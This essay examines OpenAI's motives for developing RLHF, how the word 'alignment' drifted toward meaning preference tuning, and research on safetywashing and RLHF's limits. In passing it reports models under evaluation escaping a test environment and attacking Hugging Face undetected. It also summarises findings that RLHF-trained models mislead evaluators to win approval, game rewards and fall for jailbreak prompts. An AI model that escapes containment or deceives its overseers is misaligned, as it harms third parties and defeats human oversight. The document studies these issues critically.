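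The total number of safety staff at OpenAI has probably grown. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety, and said that some of the disbanded teams' research continued elsewhere (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). But his count included people who build guardrails, write rules for model behavior and carry out investigations, while Hilton had counted only alignment researchers. Some of this work is also no longer entirely voluntary. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025.

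Much of the alignment work OpenAI now describes publicly concerns models it has already built or is training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers standard tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behavior. Since November, four outside organizations have been assessing its models' alignment and its safeguards, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Some of this resembles the Superalignment plan, which also included automated searches for bad behavior.

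By 2026, though, such work had become useful to the business. That year, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The breakout went on for months before anyone noticed, according to The Next Web. No company could safely sell its customers agents that did this. Research on supervising AI is therefore much weaker evidence of an alignment motive now than it was in 2018.

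OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to slow the development of its next model is more telling. The company had found that the model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time, so a delay was unwelcome, but another attack would have hurt the share sale more.

In 2026 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also brought back Christiano, the person most responsible for RLHF, by appointing him to its board and safety committee. It mentioned both his leadership of alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and his work on RLHF. He wrote that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". The appointment suggests that the foundation wanted an expert who might disagree with the company. He has a role in oversight but doesn't control the research budget.

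### Testimony from Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman and the company, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Several people testified about OpenAI's priorities at the trial in 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

The earliest relevant testimony came from Achiam, who described a clash with Musk in 2018. He had told Musk that racing to build AGI was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk had called him a jackass. At the next staff meeting, his colleagues gave him a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Achiam supported OpenAI's leaders at the trial, but he seems unlikely to have invented the trophy. It is evidence that people at OpenAI openly valued caution while the safety team was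 developing RLHF, though it doesn't show what the leadership was willing to fund.

Rosie Campbell, a former employee called as a witness by Musk's lawyers, joined OpenAI in 2021, while the alignment team was working on InstructGPT. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the company was "very research-focused" at that time and became more concerned with products while she was there. This agrees with Kelton's recollection that researchers and product staff had separate plans before ChatGPT. But Musk's case depended on a decline, so his lawyers had reason to look for a witness who remembered a better past. The research Campbell described could also have been on capabilities rather than alignment.

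Cross-examined about the cost of computing power, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed a great deal of it for commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman disagreed in his own testimony, arguing that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If he is right, selling products and pursuing safety needn't conflict, because products pay for the computers that safety research requires. But by most accounts, Superalignment's researchers couldn't get enough computing time, even though the company had many more computers than before.

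None of this testimony explains why OpenAI funded RLHF.

### Reading earlier motives from later spending

The treatment of Superalignment is good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders put first in 2023 and 2024. It is weaker evidence of their priorities in 2017 or 2020, because the company had changed so much. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that in the six months after ChatGPT's release OpenAI went from "basically not a company to a whole big company", and that nobody in 2019 had expected it to become a giant consumer business. Leaders who sincerely cared about alignment in 2020 might have behaved differently once millions of people were overloading their servers. The leadership had also changed. Altman and Brockman were there throughout, but Amodei had left before ChatGPT, and Sutskever had lost his influence by the time the worst of the shortage began.

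The method used earlier for weighing facts gives a rough sense of how much this matters. Suppose leaders who backed RLHF for its commercial value had an 80 percent chance of neglecting a team like Superalignment three years later, and leaders who backed it for alignment had a 50 percent chance, because the pressure after ChatGPT was so great. A reader who began undecided would then put the probability of a commercial motive at 0.80/(0.80 + 0.50), or about 62 percent. These numbers are again invented. A reader who thinks sincere leaders would have resisted the pressure would use a figure below 50 percent, which makes a commercial motive more likely.

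Altman also told Stratechery in 2025 that OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before it opened the API, but hadn't thought its models were good enough. He didn't say that anyone had funded RLHF for this purpose. But if he remembers correctly, at least some people at OpenAI had a product in mind by early 2020 that would depend on getting a language model to respond helpfully. At that time, the safety team was still teaching its models to summarize Reddit posts.

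## How the alignment label shaped outside views of RLHF

People outside OpenAI couldn't see its budgets or research plans. In January 2022, most of them knew about its work on human feedback from the InstructGPT announcement, in which OpenAI credited "techniques developed through our alignment research".

### Early reactions

On the day of the announcement, Kahn devoted a special edition of his Fortune newsletter to it. He wrote that OpenAI had made significant progress on "The Alignment Problem". He explained that the problem gets harder as systems become more capable, and that OpenAI cared about it because it hoped to build artificial general intelligence. He added that the company "already has an alignment problem on its hands" with the API, its only commercial product.

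In two paragraphs, Kahn went from the dangers of future machines to customers' complaints about GPT-3. He was open about the commercial side, calling InstructGPT "safer and more trustworthy", which he thought was what mattered to most businesses once a model performed well enough. He also included Leike's warnings that the model could still ignore instructions or write something toxic, and that someone could easily teach it to be more racist or sexist. He ended by saying it was good to know that companies like OpenAI were thinking hard about the problem and making some progress.

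Some of his details were wrong in ways that made the alignment label more convincing. He described training with human comparisons and a reward mechanism, then reported that OpenAI had made the resulting model its default, but OpenAI had trained the default models without reinforcement learning. Fortune's readers would have wrongly thought that the product already used OpenAI's full method.

In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post on a website for MIT Media Lab alumni, a machine-learning researcher called the InstructGPT work fantastic and mentioned its "obvious alignment angle". The researcher thought people who cared only about capabilities should be interested too, since a model had matched one with about 100 times as many parameters. The post suggested studying the algorithm's effects separately from those of the human preference data.

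### OpenAI's August 2022 statement

Seven months later, Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu set out OpenAI's plan in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). It had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other AI systems, and training them to do alignment research. The main example of the first part was InstructGPT, which the researchers said took about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

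OpenAI presented selling the model as part of its research. It described the API as "a very useful environment for our alignment research" because customers brought a wide range of tasks that they were willing to pay for. Through the API, for example, OpenAI learned that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the base models, which it hadn't noticed in tests on public benchmarks.

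In the statement, OpenAI said it didn't expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, but valued it as a building block for methods such as debate and amplification. It had trained a model to criticize summaries, and the model's comments helped people find 50 percent more flaws. OpenAI also admitted that it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability, and that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with training signals. It would have had little reason to publish these doubts if it had wanted only the prestige of alignment research.

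However, the statement also called RLHF "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today", although OpenAI still hadn't used reinforcement learning to train the API's default model.

Other writers described the plan less cautiously than OpenAI had. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is OpenAI's plan for making AI safer?* mentioned all three parts, but presented RLHF as the basic concept and compared it to training a dog. The Decoder, a technology news site, retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story about an AI system that makes paperclips and discovers that human bodies are useful raw material. It then wrote that OpenAI's research met Bostrom's demands "at least to some extent", since he wanted AI to learn what people want. A reader might have concluded that RLHF, which OpenAI had used to get GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing, would also protect against a system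 like the one in Bostrom's story. But OpenAI's researchers had written that aligning the API was much easier than aligning artificial general intelligence.

### What "aligned" came to mean

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to research from around 2016 on preventing powerful future systems from taking control, and describes three meanings that researchers now give it. The last column of this table applies each meaning to the finding that labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

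| Meaning | An aligned system | What the labelers' preference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Does what people want it to do | InstructGPT was more aligned |
| Social judiciousness | Doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends | Little, and tests of bias found no significant improvement |
| Takeover avoidance | Doesn't pursue harmful outcomes in the world | Almost nothing, since labelers could check every answer |

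Jha and colleagues treat "alignment as fine-tuning" as a version of task reliability, and cite the InstructGPT paper as perhaps its most notable source. In that paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that language models were "not aligned with their users" because they could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. The three meanings of alignment can also conflict. A model that makes fewer things up is more reliable, but someone worried about AI takeover might object if the improvement also made a dangerous system better at deceiving its overseers.

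Papers soon used "alignment" for almost any tuning on human preferences. Gwern Branwen's *'preference learning' directory* lists a 2023 paper, "Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization". In that title, "alignment" means training a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make pictures that people like better. Direct preference optimization does this by training on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

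By 2025, papers used "alignment" in this sense without explaining it. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls one training stage the "alignment phase". *CS-54k* (2025), a project on answering questions about AI research papers, discusses its fine-tuning methods under "LLM alignment" and credits InstructGPT with the standard recipe. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers use RLHF both to make a model's outputs "safe" and to "align" them with people's preferences about tasks such as planning and summarizing. This wording treats safety as separate from alignment, which here means making the model useful.

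*RLHF* (2025) surveys "language model alignment" but includes only methods that use reinforcement learning or explicit preference optimization. By that rule, the first InstructGPT models, which only imitated labelers' answers, wouldn't count as alignment, and neither would research on what happens inside a model.

Examples like these show that the usage exists, but they are weaker evidence of a general shift than a count would be, because anyone who looks for examples will find some. Two reviews from 2026 give counts. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, searched Google Scholar and sorted alignment papers into four categories. The categories were fairly balanced in 2022, but by 2025 the one containing RLHF and similar methods made up 82.9 percent of the papers. The 2025 data end in January. A bigger problem is that the search counted a paper as alignment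 research if it mentioned language models together with a term such as "RLHF" or "instruction tuning". The result shows how fast work on these methods grew, but it can't show that researchers changed what they meant by alignment, because the search counted such work as alignment in every year.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) relied on human readers as well as search terms. Dönmez and Falenska narrowed 37,260 abstracts from an archive of computational linguistics papers published since 2022 to 281 papers on alignment as a social question. Their search terms included "feedback", "reinforcement" and "preferences", which favored papers on RLHF. The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as optimizing for preferences, while 66 dealt with values, morals or culture. When annotators recorded what each paper was trying to align, their most common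 label was "underspecified". Dönmez and Falenska advise researchers who have data only on general preferences not to write about "human values" unless they can justify doing so.

Neither review compares papers from before and after InstructGPT, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative evidence for their argument. The evidence that the meaning of "alignment" shifted is therefore still mainly dated examples.

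Alignment researchers were partly responsible for the shift. Christiano's definition of an aligned system, one that is trying to do what people want, can apply to a chatbot as well as to a superintelligence. In one forum discussion, a participant thought that most senior alignment researchers had avoided describing present-day models as more or less aligned, and another replied that Anthropic had described models this way in its early papers on AI assistants.

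### A starting point for other research

Other alignment researchers besides Neel Nanda were glad that RLHF spread. They thought it had changed habits at AI companies, which might otherwise have trained their systems on whatever a computer could score automatically, such as winning games or proving theorems, and hoped that the systems would turn out helpful. People could make this argument without trusting RLHF very far. One summary of it accepted that relying on human feedback alone would probably lead to an AI takeover.

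RLHF also gave researchers something to compare new ideas with. In his 2023 defense of RLHF, Christiano argued that it is hard to interest people in a problem RLHF would not fix until someone has built RLHF and seen the problem remain. One forum commenter recalled that a decade earlier, people had wondered how anyone could write human values into a reward function. The commenter counted it as progress that people now took it for granted that companies would train on human feedback.

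In another forum discussion, someone tentatively raised the familiar objection that alignment researchers could have left RLHF to companies. Another participant agreed as a rule of thumb, but thought that safety researchers might try versions of RLHF that companies wouldn't bother with. They gave the example of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that had tried to make its reward model's error rate extremely low.

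There is some evidence that RLHF attracted more researchers. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), a group of 32 researchers mostly at universities, cataloged the method's flaws at length. They credited the 2017 paper with a key role in directing reinforcement learning researchers' attention to human feedback, the kind of follow-up Christiano had hoped for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that free RLHF software let people outside the large companies work on it too.

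But counting everyone who works on RLHF would greatly exaggerate how many people work on the problems Christiano had in mind. In the same 2023 defense, he warned readers to reject "a vague association" between RLHF progress and alignment progress. He wanted each project to come with an argument that it would help fix an important failure. His examples included getting correct answers where people can't judge them, preventing rare but disastrous failures, and dealing with models that seem to have information they leave out of their answers to users. He later added that people overestimated how much RLHF changed a system's behavior compared with other kinds of training.

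### Safetywashing

If people assume that better RLHF means safer AI, a company can get credit for safety by improving its product. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word for misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. They examined whether popular alignment tests measured anything different from ordinary capability.

They collected the results of 26 language models tuned for chat or instructions on 12 capabilities tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on the same scale and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of results that varied most among the models. This sum explained about 71 percent of the variation among the models, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

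They then checked whether the models came in the same order on the alignment tests, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models, listed from most to least capable, come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on an alignment test. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent.

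Ren and colleagues used two alignment tests. In MT-Bench, an AI system grades answers to 80 questions that continue over several turns. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench and capabilities score | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena and capabilities score | 62.1% |
| MT-Bench and computing power used in training | 79.8% |
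| Chatbot Arena and computing power used in training | 61.5% |
| One capabilities test and another, on average | 67.5% |
| SAT and ACT mathematics scores of students | 81.5% |

MT-Bench scores correlated more strongly with general capability than capabilities tests did, on average, with one another. A company could therefore get a higher "alignment" score by training a larger model and announce it as progress on safety.

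Ren and colleagues also describe an argument that alignment has become "business alignment" because developers reduce human values to preferences, and then preferences to what customers want from tasks such as completing code or editing text. The researchers list this among several intuitive arguments for and against alignment research that they consider unreliable without measurements, although the correlations are what one would expect if this one were true.

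The study is more informative about the tests than about RLHF. All 26 models had already been tuned in some way, so comparing them can't show how much tuning helps, which the InstructGPT experiments could. Ren and colleagues partly address this with a separate analysis of base models, in which MT-Bench still had a 64.2 percent correlation with capabilities and some of the best base models outscored many chat models. But they didn't compare the same model before and after RLHF. Their results are good evidence that a high score on these tests doesn't prove that a model is safe. The results don't show that RLHF contributes nothing, or that anyone meant to mislead, since a researcher can honestly mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

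### A useful method with limits

Casper and colleagues took RLHF seriously as a training method and asked which of its problems better engineering could solve. They called a problem tractable if developers could address it by doing RLHF better, and fundamental if fully solving it would require another method.

Casper and colleagues considered it a tractable problem that evaluators make careless mistakes or can't see enough of what is happening, as with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object. They considered it a fundamental problem that people can't always judge difficult work, even when they have all the information. They cited an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They also considered it fundamental that a model can win approval by misleading people.

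"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" notes that RLHF seems to improve a system's average behavior, but that its effect on the worst behavior is unclear. Models trained with RLHF had still leaked private information, invented facts and fallen for prompts designed to get around their rules. The paper includes the heading "RLHF is Not All You Need" and recommends that developers use other safeguards alongside RLHF and disclose how they chose their evaluators and tested their reward models. It also calls for a closer look at the relationship between "RLHF as an alignment strategy and RLHF as an engineering tool", which tends to be obscured when both are simply called "alignment".

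Later critics focused on what companies promised. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) disputes the claim that RLHF makes commercial models conform to human values by making them helpful, harmless and honest. Bao and colleagues object to judging RLHF by average scores, though they don't reject the method. If a security expert asks for code to find weaknesses in a system, a good assistant might first ask whether the expert has permission to test that system. An evaluation that scores only a single reply may penalize that question as unhelpful.

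Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreements among the people affected or missing information, and gave them to four current models. Only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses fully recognized and handled the difficulty, or 27.2 percent if partial successes count. The researchers designed the prompts to expose such failures, so the figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They also didn't test whether RLHF caused the failures.

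Some of the disagreement is about how much a method has to achieve before it counts as progress. In one forum exchange, a critic saw no difference in principle between RLHF and any other way of rewarding a system. The defender replied that a system can train on human feedback for longer than on earlier kinds of reward before it starts doing things nobody wanted. The 2020 summaries fit both views, since they improved with training on human feedback at first, then got much worse when there was too much of it.

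### Two questions that readers merged

Whether OpenAI's researchers meant RLHF as alignment research is a separate question from whether RLHF aligns AI systems. A chemist can sincerely look for a malaria drug and discover a dye instead.

Kahn treated OpenAI's reasons for the work as evidence of its effects. He explained why OpenAI worried about artificial general intelligence, reported that customers and reviewers preferred InstructGPT, and concluded that the company was making progress on the alignment problem. The customers' preference was evidence of progress only in making models perform tasks reliably. Kahn connected the work to more powerful systems by citing OpenAI's reasons for doing it.

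OpenAI's wording was still in use four years later. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, calls RLHF "the foundational technique of the current era in AI alignment". It cites Lowe and Leike's statement that OpenAI used RLHF "to make our models safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and also mentions criticism of RLHF from inside the laboratories. The statement is the company's description of its own aims, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI was trying to do, but not of whether RLHF makes models safer.

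Critics also confused RLHF's effects with its developers' motives, inferring bad motives from the method's effects. John Wentworth accused the developers of paying lip service to alignment. He could have been right that the method did harm even if he was wrong about the people, as he later accepted he was in the case of WebGPT.

Other people took RLHF's commercial success as a reason to dismiss AI alignment altogether. When Google and Microsoft were launching their chatbots, a post on the newsletter Interconnects, *"AI alignment" and uncalibrated discourse on AI*, complained that Twitter users were winning approval by mocking AI alignment, for instance as "only a business reality". This conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can make money from a method called alignment while the problem of supervising more capable systems remains unsolved. It was still understandable for someone who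 had met the word only in connection with chatbots.
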